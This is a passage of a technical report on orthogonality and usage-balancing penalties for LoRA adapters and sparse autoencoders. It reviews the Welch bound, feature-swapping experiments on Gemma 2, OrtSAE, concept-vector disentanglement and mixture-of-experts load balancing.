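In the French-and-questions adapter, the original write directions were (2, 0) and (0, 1), which gives a penalty of zero. After the change of basis they were (1, ½) and (1, −½). Their dot product is 0.75, so the penalty is $2 \times 0.75^2 \approx 1.13$.

Rescaling the weights lowers this number, just as it lowers a covariance penalty: halving $B$ and doubling $A$ divides it by 16 and leaves every angle unchanged. The remedy is also similar. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of the two columns turns it into a cosine:

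$$c_{ij} = \frac{b_i \cdot b_j}{\lVert b_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}, \qquad R = \sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}^2$$

The mixed adapter now has a cosine of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.72, whatever the scale of $B$. Writing $\hat b_i$ for $b_i$ divided by its length, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial b_i} = \frac{4}{\lVert b_i\rVert}\sum_{j\neq i} c_{ij}\,(\hat b_j - c_{ij}\,\hat b_i)$$

The bracketed term is the part of $\hat b_j$ at right angles to $b_i$. A small step therefore turns $b_i$ and leaves its length almost unchanged. The factor $1/\lVert b_i\rVert$ gives short columns very large gradients. Since $B$ starts at zero in LoRA, a penalty on write directions needs a small constant in the denominator.

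Another way to fix the lengths is to penalise $\lVert B^TB - I\rVert_F^2$ with the diagonal included. The diagonal entries of $B^TB$ are the squared lengths, so this pulls every length towards 1. In a plain adapter this is harmless, because $A$ can absorb the differences in strength between channels.

The singular value decomposition of $BA$ can also give a plain LoRA adapter orthogonal read directions and orthogonal write directions at the same time, without changing its function. With TopK selection, as with decorrelation, separating the directions may increase the task loss.

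The penalty happened to be lower for the readable version of the French-and-questions adapter. If $B$ had doubled both coordinates instead of only the first, the mixed write directions would have been at right angles, like the mixed read directions, and the penalty would have been zero for both versions.

### Orthogonal directions and uncorrelated activations

Channels can have orthogonal directions but correlated activations, or uncorrelated activations but directions that are not orthogonal, as two small examples show. Suppose the two input coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8.

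| Read directions | Cosine between directions | Correlation between activations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) | −0.62 | 0 |

In the first row, each channel copies one coordinate, so the channels are as correlated as the coordinates. In the second row, channel 2 subtracts 0.8 times the first coordinate from the second. This removes the part of the second coordinate that the first predicts, but it makes the channels' directions overlap.

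If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the covariance between two activations is $a_i^T\Sigma a_j$, whereas the orthogonality penalty uses $a_i^Ta_j$. The two are proportional for every pair of directions only when $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Write directions are even less related to correlation, because $B$ is not used to compute the activations. Two channels with the same read direction always fire together, even if their write directions are orthogonal, so they act as a single channel that writes $b_1 + b_2$.

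Decorrelation can therefore be seen as orthogonality under a different inner product, one that weights directions by how much the data vary along them. Other inner products are possible, so a claim that features are orthogonal is incomplete unless it specifies which one it uses. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, measures overlap with the matrix $(DD^T)^{-1}$, where the columns of $D$ are an SAE's directions, and finds that sparse training leads to approximately orthogonal directions by that measure.

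### How many directions fit at right angles?

A space with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ directions that are all at right angles to each other. The running state of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the 64 write directions of one adapter can all be at right angles. But if two matrices in each of the model's 26 layers each wrote to the running state through 64 channels, there would be 3,328 write directions, and they could not all be at right angles.

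The Welch bound, published in 1974, gives the minimum overlap. Let $D$ have $d$ columns of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $d > m$, and let $G = D^TD$ be the matrix of their cosines. The diagonal entries of $G$ are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, because all the columns lie in $m$ dimensions. The squares of $m$ numbers with a fixed sum are smallest when the numbers are equal, here $d/m$ each. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of all the squared entries of $G$, so

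$$\sum_{j,k} G_{jk}^2 \;\geq\; m\left(\frac{d}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{d^2}{m}$$

Subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the $d(d-1)$ remaining entries gives a lower bound on the average squared cosine, $\mu$:

$$\mu \;\geq\; \frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}$$

For an SAE with 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the lower bound on the average squared cosine is 0.00042, which corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.0205. The largest absolute cosine must be at least that large. The pentagon in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues meets the bound exactly, with an average squared cosine of 0.375, the minimum for five directions in a plane.

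Random directions are already nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* derives that the cosine between two random directions in $m$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.0208 for 2,304 dimensions. A random dictionary is thus within 2% of the best possible root-mean-square overlap, so a penalty can usefully remove only the additional overlap that training creates. The same is true of an adapter, because $A$ starts out random. Its 64 read directions begin with a total penalty of only about 1.75, spread over 4,032 off-diagonal entries.

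### From overlap to side effects

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, care about overlap between directions because they want to change one feature in a model without disturbing the others. Suppose an activation is a sum of features, $x = \sum_j z_j f_j$, with directions $f_j$ of length 1, and the rest of the model reads each feature $k$ as $f_k \cdot x$. Increasing feature $j$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta f_j$ to $x$, which changes the reading of feature $k$ by $\delta\,(f_k \cdot f_j)$. If the cosine between $f_j$ and $f_k$ is 0.6, adding 10 to feature $j$ adds 6 to the reading of feature $k$.

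Squaring these unwanted changes, adding them up over $k$ and averaging over $j$ gives $\delta^2(d-1)\mu$. Miller and colleagues use this to bound the effect on the model's output. Let $Y^{(j)}$ be the vector of output probabilities if only feature $j$ had changed, and $\hat Y^{(j)}$ the vector that results in practice. Then

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} E\lVert Y^{(j)} - \hat Y^{(j)}\rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2}\lVert U\rVert^2\Big(E\lVert (G-I)z\rVert^2 + \delta^2(d-1)\mu\Big)$$

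Here $U$ is the matrix that turns features into output scores, and $\lVert U\rVert$ is the most it can stretch any vector. The first term in the brackets is interference that was present before the intervention, and the second is what the intervention adds. If $K$ features chosen at random are active, with independent values of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the first term becomes $K\sigma^2(d-1)\mu$. Both terms are then proportional to the average squared cosine, which Miller and colleagues call the dictionary's mean self-coherence. (The largest cosine also matters, for a theorem on when sparse codes are unique.)

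The bound is loose for large dictionaries. By the Welch bound, $(d-1)\mu$ is at least $(d-m)/m$, or about 27 for 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions. So even in the best arrangement, the combined squared size of the unwanted changes is about 27 times that of the intended one, although each feature's share is tiny. The theorem also leaves out TopK selection, which discards most small values in a real SAE. Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with 12 directions in 8 dimensions. The mismatch was lower with a coherence of 0.071 than with 0.138 (random directions) or 0.855, but they note that the bounds were not tight.

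The theorem is also difficult to apply to adapters, because it uses the same direction to write and read a feature, whereas LoRA channel $k$ reads along $a_k$ and writes along $b_k$. If channel $j$ is in an earlier layer than channel $k$, changing $j$ directly disturbs $k$ in proportion to $a_k \cdot b_j$, and a penalty on $B^TB$ doesn't limit this. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a suitable kind of penalty, which pushes one feature's encoder direction to be orthogonal to another's decoder direction, but applies it only to the top-level features of a hierarchical SAE.

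### The experiment on Gemma 2 2B

Miller and colleagues trained their models in two stages. They first took a pretrained TopK SAE with 65,536 features, set it to keep 20 active per token, and fine-tuned it for one epoch on MetaMathQA, a set of about 395,000 maths problems with worked answers. The loss was the relative reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared dot products between pairs of decoder directions. They compared $\lambda = 0$, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step, so each pair was penalised about once every 4,100 steps.

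In the second stage, they froze the SAE's decoder and placed the SAE after layer 13 of 26, so that the later layers received only its output. They then trained the SAE's remaining weights and a rank-128 LoRA on the attention matrices for another epoch. The penalty never applied to the LoRA's own channels, so the results are about SAE features in a fine-tuned model and extend to adapter channels only by analogy.

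The sum of squared dot products fell steadily as $\lambda$ rose. Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, didn't differ significantly between the penalised models and the unpenalised one.

For the main test, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that represented male first names and wrote versions of 30 GSM8K problems with each name. Wherever the name's feature was active, they set it to zero and inserted the feature for one of the other 11 names, which gave 3,960 cases. The inserted name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty, and this share rose steadily to 74.9% at $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. Maths accuracy stayed between 60% and 66% for every combination of penalty and insertion strength.

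In another example, replacing the feature for "Mike" with one that fired on text about aquariums made the model write about Aquaman instead. It still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year. The aquarium feature's automatic description was "Aquarium capacity or fish population size", which missed its role as a prefix.

Two other measures compared answers before and after the swap. Text overlap (ROUGE-L recall) is the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order, so higher is better. Feature shift (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the distribution of active SAE features changed, so lower is better.

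| λ | Names: text overlap | Names: feature shift | Animals: text overlap | Animals: feature shift | Locations: text overlap | Locations: feature shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

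For names, both measures got worse at the two middle values of $\lambda$ and were slightly better than the baseline only at the strictest value. Miller and colleagues regard the middle results as inconclusive. They also write that the strictest penalty significantly increased text overlap on locations, but in their figures that increase is on animals, and overlap on locations is marginally lower than without the penalty. They report a significantly lower feature shift on all three sets, but the confidence intervals for animals overlap.

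The clearest gain is in inserting a feature, and the evidence for fewer side effects is weaker. With animals, even the insertion gain was small (90.6% to 93.4%), although maths accuracy rose from 62.8% to 72.5%. Location names often didn't appear in the answers, because the solutions rarely needed to repeat them. In a second experiment, on Llama 3.2 1B with an SAE of 14,336 features, inserted names again appeared more often as the penalty grew. The two strictest settings also removed the old name more reliably.

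The penalty didn't make features easier to describe. Llama 3.1 8B wrote descriptions of features in each SAE, then picked which of five snippets matched a description. It was right 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, with no significant difference between penalty strengths. The scoring used 300 descriptions, so the margin of error is about 6 points for a score near 42%, and the test could have missed a modest effect.

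At $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ the SAE also used only about two thirds as many features as without the penalty. That might itself reduce the feature shift, since an answer has fewer features to move between. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* reports the opposite effect: its penalty greatly reduced the number of dead features. The effect of separating directions on the number of features in use evidently varies.

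The penalty formula doesn't divide by column length, and the paper doesn't specify whether training kept the decoder columns at length 1, as the theorem assumes. If the columns shrank, this caused some of the fall in the penalty, and a fixed insertion strength added a smaller vector. The name results were similar at four insertion strengths, so shrinkage probably doesn't explain them. Each value of $\lambda$ had only one training run, and the 3,960 cases share 30 problems and 12 names, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

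Miller and colleagues list two limitations. They tested one SAE position in each model, in the middle or later layers, where features tend to be high-level. They also didn't test interventions on features that the answer depends on, since changing a name doesn't change the arithmetic.

### Penalties on other sets of directions

In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs from the start with an orthogonality penalty on the decoder directions. At each step, they randomly divided 65,536 directions into 8 chunks, found each direction's highest cosine similarity with another in its chunk, and averaged the squares of these maxima. Cosine similarity ignores length, so shrinking the weights doesn't reduce the penalty. Because the chunks are random, every pair of directions eventually shares one, although Miller and colleagues describe their own penalty as global by comparison.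 A more important difference is that OrtSAE penalises only each direction's closest neighbour in its chunk, while Miller and colleagues penalise every pair they sample.

Korznikov and colleagues were trying to reduce absorption (a specific feature taking over from a general one) and composition, in which independent features such as "red" and "square" merge into a single "red square" feature. In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 70 active features per token, absorption fell by 65% and composition by 15%. They repeated the comparison at layer 20 of two models, with an otherwise similar SAE as the baseline:

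| | Gemma-2-2B, baseline | Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | Llama-3-8B, baseline | Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.843 | 0.836 | 0.769 | 0.762 |
| Mean cosine with nearest direction | 0.354 | 0.112 | 0.327 | 0.107 |
| Composition | 0.490 | 0.340 | 0.461 | 0.316 |
| Absorption | 0.220 | 0.095 | 0.148 | 0.070 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.308 | 0.322 | 0.103 | 0.151 |

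The nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.11 is close to the about 0.09 expected for 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The penalty removed nearly all the overlap that training normally adds and worsened reconstruction by less than one percentage point.

Some of the improvements follow almost directly from the penalty. The composition score measures how well a second, smaller SAE can rebuild the decoder directions from a few shared parts, which is hard to do when the directions are nearly orthogonal. Korznikov and colleagues report that 9% of OrtSAE's features were unique (cosine below 0.2 with every baseline feature), compared with 1.5% for the baseline, but a random direction would usually pass that test too. The lower absorption is better evidence because it is measured on tasks such as detecting a word's first letter. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from broad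 to specific, had even less absorption (0.015 and 0.022) without an orthogonality penalty, but they reconstructed activations less accurately.

OrtSAE made little difference on the measures closest to interpretability and control. A language model's predictions of when a feature would fire, based on a description of the feature, were about equally accurate for all the SAEs. OrtSAE also scored about the same on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without affecting the others. Together with the results of Miller and colleagues, this suggests that reducing overlap between directions doesn't by itself make features easier to describe.

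Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, apply a penalty called OrthoReg to the weight update $\Delta W$ itself:

$$\lVert \Delta W^T\Delta W - I\rVert_F^2$$

OrthoReg is intended to improve model merging. In the experiments, an image model was fine-tuned separately on eight classification tasks, and all eight updates were then added to the original weights. With LoRA on the attention layers, OrthoReg raised the merged model's average accuracy from 73.8% to 76.0%, from 75.5% to 79.7% and from 87.0% to 89.2% on three sizes of model. It also improved forgetting, where an update is subtracted to remove a task. On the largest model, accuracy on the unwanted task fell to 13.9% instead of 22.2%, though accuracy on ImageNet was also lower, at 74.5% instead of 75.8%.

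Here the orthogonal vectors are the columns of $\Delta W$, which describe how the update responds to each input coordinate, and not the adapter's channels. If $\Delta W = BA$, the penalty depends only on the product, so changing the basis of the channels doesn't affect it, and it can't favour one set of channels over another. The penalty also can't reach zero, because an update with 768 columns and rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values, which leaves a penalty of at least 752. The formula also controls the size of the update, and the theoretical argument by Liu and colleagues relies on both size and angle, so the gains may not be due to orthogonality alone. They measured accuracy and the overlap between whole task updates, but didn't examine whether anyone could interpret the result.

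The third method starts from concepts that people have labelled. A concept activation vector points from a network's activations on images without a concept towards those on images with it. When the vectors are fitted separately, those for "beard" and "necktie" overlap because both are common in photographs of men. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted all the vectors together and added $\lVert CC^T - I\rVert_F^2$ to the loss, where the rows of $C$ are the vectors. They tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, and on synthetic bird images in which they had correlated the beak and tail types.

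Within 300 epochs, the vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal and still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. In an image generator, adding the original "necktie" vector could also add a moustache, while the orthogonal vector added only the necktie. Erogullari and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty will probably produce random orthogonal directions that no longer match their concepts.

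Labels prevent a moderate orthogonality penalty from producing vectors that mix concepts, because each vector has its own data to fit. An adapter's channels have no such labels, and the task loss constrains only their combined effect, so a channel trained with the penalty can still represent a mixture of concepts.

### Related concepts may need to overlap

Some concepts may have overlapping directions for good reason. An activation that represents a mammal should presumably also represent an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) make this precise. They argue that increasing "animal" shouldn't change whether the model favours mammals over birds, and they prove that the vector for a general concept $p$ must then be orthogonal to the difference between a specific concept $q$ and $p$:

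$$p \cdot (q - p) = 0$$

Under hierarchical orthogonality, a parent concept's vector $p$ is orthogonal to $q - p$, where $q$ is the vector of a child concept. The parent and child vectors themselves overlap, because $p \cdot q = \lVert p\rVert^2$ and their cosine, $\lVert p\rVert / \lVert q\rVert$, is always positive. For instance, if "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" is (1, 1, 0) and "bird" is (1, 0, 1), then "animal" has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others, and the cosine between "mammal" and "bird" is 0.5. An orthogonality penalty would push all three apart.

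Park and colleagues tested the theory on the output vocabulary of Gemma-2B, using 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Concepts close together in the hierarchy had similar vectors. They then added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the model's final state. On average, this raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 and lowered the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by 0.06, though individual pairs of words varied by about 1.2.

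*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the interpretation of the orthogonality in these results. It found similar orthogonality when it repeated the analysis with emotions, with nonsense categories made of unrelated words, and with random vectors in place of the trained ones. Even "joy" and "sadness" came out orthogonal, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. This happens because Park and colleagues first transform the word vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, which makes most vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly orthogonal.

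This criticism weakens the evidence for overlap less. When Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors, general and specific concepts such as "animal" and "mammal" still had similar directions, because the words for mammals are a subset of the words for animals. But the similarity between sibling concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" disappeared, so the method alone can't explain it. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) also finds that SAE features that are active together have directions closer together than chance would predict. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical geometry to which words appear together. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the results of Park and colleagues cover only the output layer and single-token concepts, and extends the question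 to intermediate layers.

Some overlap, however, is an artefact of sparse training. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained a small SAE on artificial data with orthogonal features, one of which could occur only alongside another. The SAE's latent for the specific feature absorbed the general one, so its direction became a mixture of the two. The paper proves that this lowers the SAE's loss, because one latent is active instead of two. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) formalises the same merger. If the two features are equally strong, the merged direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, the same as "mammal" and "animal" in the example above. We therefore can't tell from the angle between two directions whether their overlap is part of the model's own representation or a product of sparse training.

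Park and colleagues suggest keeping the hierarchy without the overlap by representing "animal" and the difference "mammal minus animal" as separate features. In the example these are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are at right angles. An orthogonality penalty may push channels towards this arrangement, which would be a reasonable outcome. But a text about mammals then needs two active channels instead of one, which matters when TopK selection allows only eight. The difference channel is also harder to name on its own, since it stands for whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals.

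Several methods avoid treating every pair alike:

- Erogullari and colleagues allow a different penalty weight for chosen pairs of concepts, which requires knowing which pairs to choose.
- *C²R* (2026) scales its penalty by how strongly features activate, and criticises OrtSAE's uniform penalty for endangering rare features.
- *MetaSAEs* penalises directions that a few others can rebuild. The sum of four orthogonal directions has a cosine of only 0.5 with each of them, yet the four together reproduce it exactly.
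- *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses no fixed penalty. It selects one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next, which discourages overlap between levels of a hierarchy but tolerates it within a level.

First names are sibling concepts, so on Park and colleagues' account they should share a component. In the name-swapping experiment, Miller and colleagues penalised overlap between all features, including names, and the swaps worked better with no measurable loss of accuracy. However, they then adapted the language model to the new directions, so it could have represented the shared component elsewhere. An adapter beside frozen weights has less freedom to do this, because the later layers still read the directions they learned in pretraining.

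## What does a usage penalty do, and when does balance do harm?

A usage penalty is mainly meant to prevent dead channels, which take up room in the adapter and contribute nothing. By discouraging uneven selection, it can also keep a few frequently selected channels from taking on many unrelated functions.

### How a few channels come to dominate

With TopK selection, the adapter's output on a token is the sum of $z_i b_i$ over the selected channels. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Leaving out the constant $\alpha/r$, a selected channel with a positive activation gets the gradients

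$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = z_i\,\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = (b_i \cdot \delta)\,x$$

and every other channel gets zero. A channel therefore learns only from the tokens on which TopK selects it.

Suppose $k = 1$ and two channels start with activations of 1.0 and 0.9 on French text, only because their read directions are random. TopK selects channel 1, so only channel 1 learns from the text. Its write direction moves to reduce the loss, which makes $b_1 \cdot \delta$ negative. Gradient descent then moves $a_1$ towards $x$, and channel 1 responds more strongly to this and similar text. Channel 2 stays at 0.9, so the gap between them grows.

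*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) describes the same rich-get-richer dynamic in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early in training becomes better suited to them and attracts still more, while the others get too little training to compete.

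The feedback can also work against a dominant channel. If channel 1's output makes the predictions worse, $b_1 \cdot \delta$ is positive, and gradient descent lowers channel 1's activation until channel 2 overtakes it. How often channels die in an adapter therefore has to be measured.

### From selections to a penalty

Run $N$ tokens through the adapter, and let $m_{ni}$ be 1 if TopK selects channel $i$ on token $n$ and 0 otherwise. The average usage of channel $i$ is its share of all the selections:

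$$u_i = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_{ni}$$

The shares add up to 1, and with $r$ channels, perfectly even usage means $u_i = 1/r$. Two common penalties are the squared distance from even usage and the negative entropy of average usage:

$$R_{sq} = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\Big(u_i - \frac{1}{r}\Big)^2, \qquad R_{ent} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i \ln u_i$$

where $0 \ln 0$ counts as 0. For four channels with shares of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%,

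$$R_{sq} = 0.45^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.29$$

$$R_{ent} = 0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx -0.80$$

| Usage of the four channels | Squared distance | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | −1.39 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.05 | −1.28 |
| 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% | 0.29 | −0.80 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.75 | 0 |

Both penalties rank these cases in the same order, but they put different pressure on rare channels. The derivative of the squared distance is $2(u_i - 1/r)$, which is never below −0.5 with four channels. The derivative of the negative entropy is $\ln u_i + 1$, which is −5.9 for a channel with a share of 0.1% and falls without limit as the share approaches zero.

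### A stand-in for hard selection

Gradient descent cannot optimise either formula as it stands, because $m_{ni}$ is a step function. Suppose $k = 1$ and two activations are 3.0 and 2.9. Raising the smaller one by 0.2 flips the selection, but raising it by 0.05 changes nothing. The derivative of the usage is therefore zero, even though the second channel was close to being selected.

The usual remedy is to replace the hard choice with a soft one, such as a softmax:

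$$p_{ni} = \frac{\exp(z_{ni}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_{nj}/\tau)}$$

Averaging $p_{ni}$ over the tokens gives a soft usage $\bar u_i$ that can replace $u_i$ in either penalty. With a temperature $\tau$ of 1, activations of 3.0 and 2.9 give soft shares of 0.52 and 0.48, and these shares change smoothly with the activations.

The soft usage can be a poor estimate of the hard usage, though. If channel 1 leads channel 2 by 0.1 on every token, the soft usage is still 52% to 48%, with a squared distance of about 0.001, while the hard usage is 100% to 0%, with a squared distance of 0.5. A lower temperature brings the two closer together but shrinks the gradients for channels that are far from being selected.

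The softmax also weakens the entropy penalty on channels with a small soft share, where it should be strongest. The gradient that reaches an activation includes the channel's own soft share as a factor, and $p \ln p$ goes to zero with $p$. A channel whose soft share is close to zero on every token therefore gets almost no gradient from either penalty. In an adapter with a ReLU, the derivative of the ReLU is also zero on any token where $a_i \cdot x$ is negative, so a penalty computed from the activations can't change the read direction through that token.

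### Balance across the data and concentration on each input

Even usage across a dataset is compatible with very uneven usage on any one input. Take four inputs and four channels, and let each input divide its usage among the channels:

| Arrangement | Average entropy on each input | Entropy of average usage |
|---|---|---|
| Each input uses its own channel | 0 | 1.39 |
| Every input uses all four channels equally | 1.39 | 1.39 |
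| Every input uses only channel 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants to interpret the channels would hope for the arrangement in the top row. A usage penalty alone gives the top two rows the same score, and a penalty on the entropy of each input gives the same score to the top and bottom rows. To single out the top row, the loss needs both terms, with opposite signs:

$$\lambda_c\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n) \;-\; \lambda_u\, H(\bar u)$$

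Here $H$ is entropy, $p_n$ is the distribution over channels on input $n$, and $\bar u$ is the average of $p_n$ over inputs. With equal weights, the expression is the negative of the mutual information between input and channel, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about which channel is in use. TopK selection already limits each token to $k$ channels, so an adapter with TopK mostly needs only the second term. An adapter with soft gates may need both.

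### GLoRIA

Mutual information would be a natural objective for an adapter with soft gates, but Mehralian, Farasyn and colleagues (2026), in *GLoRIA*, used only the concentration term. They adapted a Dutch speech recogniser to regional dialects with LoRA components whose strengths depend on where the recording took place. In this report's notation, the update is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r}\gamma_i(c)\,(a_i \cdot x)\,b_i$$

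where $c$ is the latitude and longitude and a small network computes the gates $\gamma_i$, which are never negative. The training loss adds two penalties. One is the entropy of the gates after dividing them by their sum, scaled so that its maximum is 1. Gates in the proportions 70:20:10:0 would score $0.80/1.39 = 0.58$, and a single open gate would score 0. The other penalises the distance of both $A$ and $B$ from having orthonormal directions. Keeping the directions near length 1 also makes the gates comparable, since a component could otherwise have a small gate and a large effect.

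The entropy term has the opposite sign to a usage penalty. It favours using a few components at each location, but no term in the loss favours using different components at different locations.

The data were 411 hours of spontaneous speech, with five dialect regions in training and four more only in testing. The table gives the average word error rate over all nine regions.

| Method | Location used | Word error rate |
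|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 128 | No | 40.36% |
| Full fine-tuning on all dialects | No | 36.45% |
| Full fine-tuning, coordinates fed to each layer | Yes | 35.69% |
| GLoRIA, rank 32 | Yes | 36.75% |
| GLoRIA, rank 128 | Yes | 34.59% |

At rank 128, GLoRIA beat full fine-tuning while training about 10% of the parameters. The large gap between GLoRIA and LoRA is weak evidence about the penalties, because LoRA had no access to the location. Mehralian and colleagues do not report a run without the entropy penalty or one without the orthonormality penalty, so the contribution of each is unknown.

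To interpret the gates, they factorised a matrix of all 6,144 gate values at 488 locations into 16 non-negative patterns. On a map, several patterns matched known dialect regions, and each region used only some of them, although the training data contained no dialect labels. This is encouraging, but each pattern is a group of gates, so it doesn't show that any single channel stands for a dialect. Some geographical order is also built in, because the gates depend only on coordinates. One of the four patterns shown matches Limburg, a region with no recordings in the training data, so it must come from the gate network extrapolating beyond its training locations, not from Limburgish speech.

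### Balancing whole adapters

*Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a true usage penalty. Its method, MARI, trains up to six small adapters that edit the same hidden state of a frozen language model to make the model's answers more truthful or less biased. During training, only the adapter with the lowest loss on an example learns from it. This creates the same feedback as TopK selection, so MARI adds a balancing term.

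A soft assignment computed from the losses stands in for the hard choice of adapter. It is a softmax of $-\ell_k/T$, where $\ell_k$ is the loss of adapter $k$ on an example. Averaging these assignments over a batch gives the usage $p_k$ of each of the $K$ adapters, and the penalty is $\sum_k (p_k - 1/K)^2$, the squared distance from even usage. Because usage depends on the losses, gradient descent can reduce the penalty by making a good adapter worse, since raising a popular adapter's loss lowers its usage.

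Using several adapters helped. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Llama 3 8B chose the right answer 28.7% of the time without any adapter, 45.8% with one and 61.8% with the full method. But no ablation removes only the balancing term, and the method also includes penalties that push the adapters' directions apart, so these results don't show how much balancing contributed.

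Performance stopped improving once there were more than a few adapters, and sometimes fell. Yu and colleagues attribute this to each adapter receiving less training signal. Balancing usage across the adapters makes this problem worse. They trained on 100 TruthfulQA questions, so dividing the questions evenly among six adapters leaves each with about 17.

### Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

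Most of what researchers know about usage penalties comes from mixture-of-experts models. The standard load-balancing loss for $n$ experts is

$$n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of selections that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is its average soft score from the router. As Hou and Yurtsever point out, only $P_i$ is differentiable, so $f_i$ acts as a fixed weight. This partly repairs the mismatch between soft and hard usage. In the example where channel 1 always leads by 0.1, $f$ is (1, 0), so the loss pushes down the score of channel 1 at full strength until the selection flips.

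If the hard and soft shares are equal, the loss becomes $n\sum_i u_i^2$. This is the squared-distance penalty multiplied by $n$, plus 1. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, express it as $n/n_{eff}$, where

$$n_{eff} = \frac{1}{\sum_i u_i^2}$$

is the effective number of experts in use. Shares of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% give an effective number of 1.85.

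*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives two reasons for balancing, which are to prevent experts from dying and to keep the processors that hold different experts equally busy. According to the survey, these aims can conflict because a model may need uneven specialisation, while the hardware works best with even loads. An adapter with 64 channels doesn't have this hardware problem, so there is less reason to enforce strict equality.

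### How much data the balance covers

Balancing can block specialisation if it applies to too little data at once. Suppose there are two channels, and one batch contains only French and the next only code. If usage must be equal within each batch, each channel has to handle half of the French and half of the code. One channel could handle all the French and the other all the code if usage only had to be equal over the two batches together.

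In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that common training software imposed the stricter version. Large training runs divide each batch among many processors, and the software computed the loss on each processor's share, often just a few texts from one domain. The researchers instead pooled the selection counts across processors before computing the loss. They also compared the two approaches for a method that balances with biases instead of a loss. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

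| Model and balancing method | Texts per balance | Perplexity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, loss | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 | 15.3 |
| 3.4 billion parameters, bias | 4 | 8.521 | 41.3 | 12.4 |
| | 512 | 8.080 | 42.7 | 14.2 |
| 15 billion parameters, loss | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 | 48.1 |
| | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
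| 43 billion parameters, loss | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 | 42.1 |
| | 128 | 5.779 | 57.3 | 46.3 |

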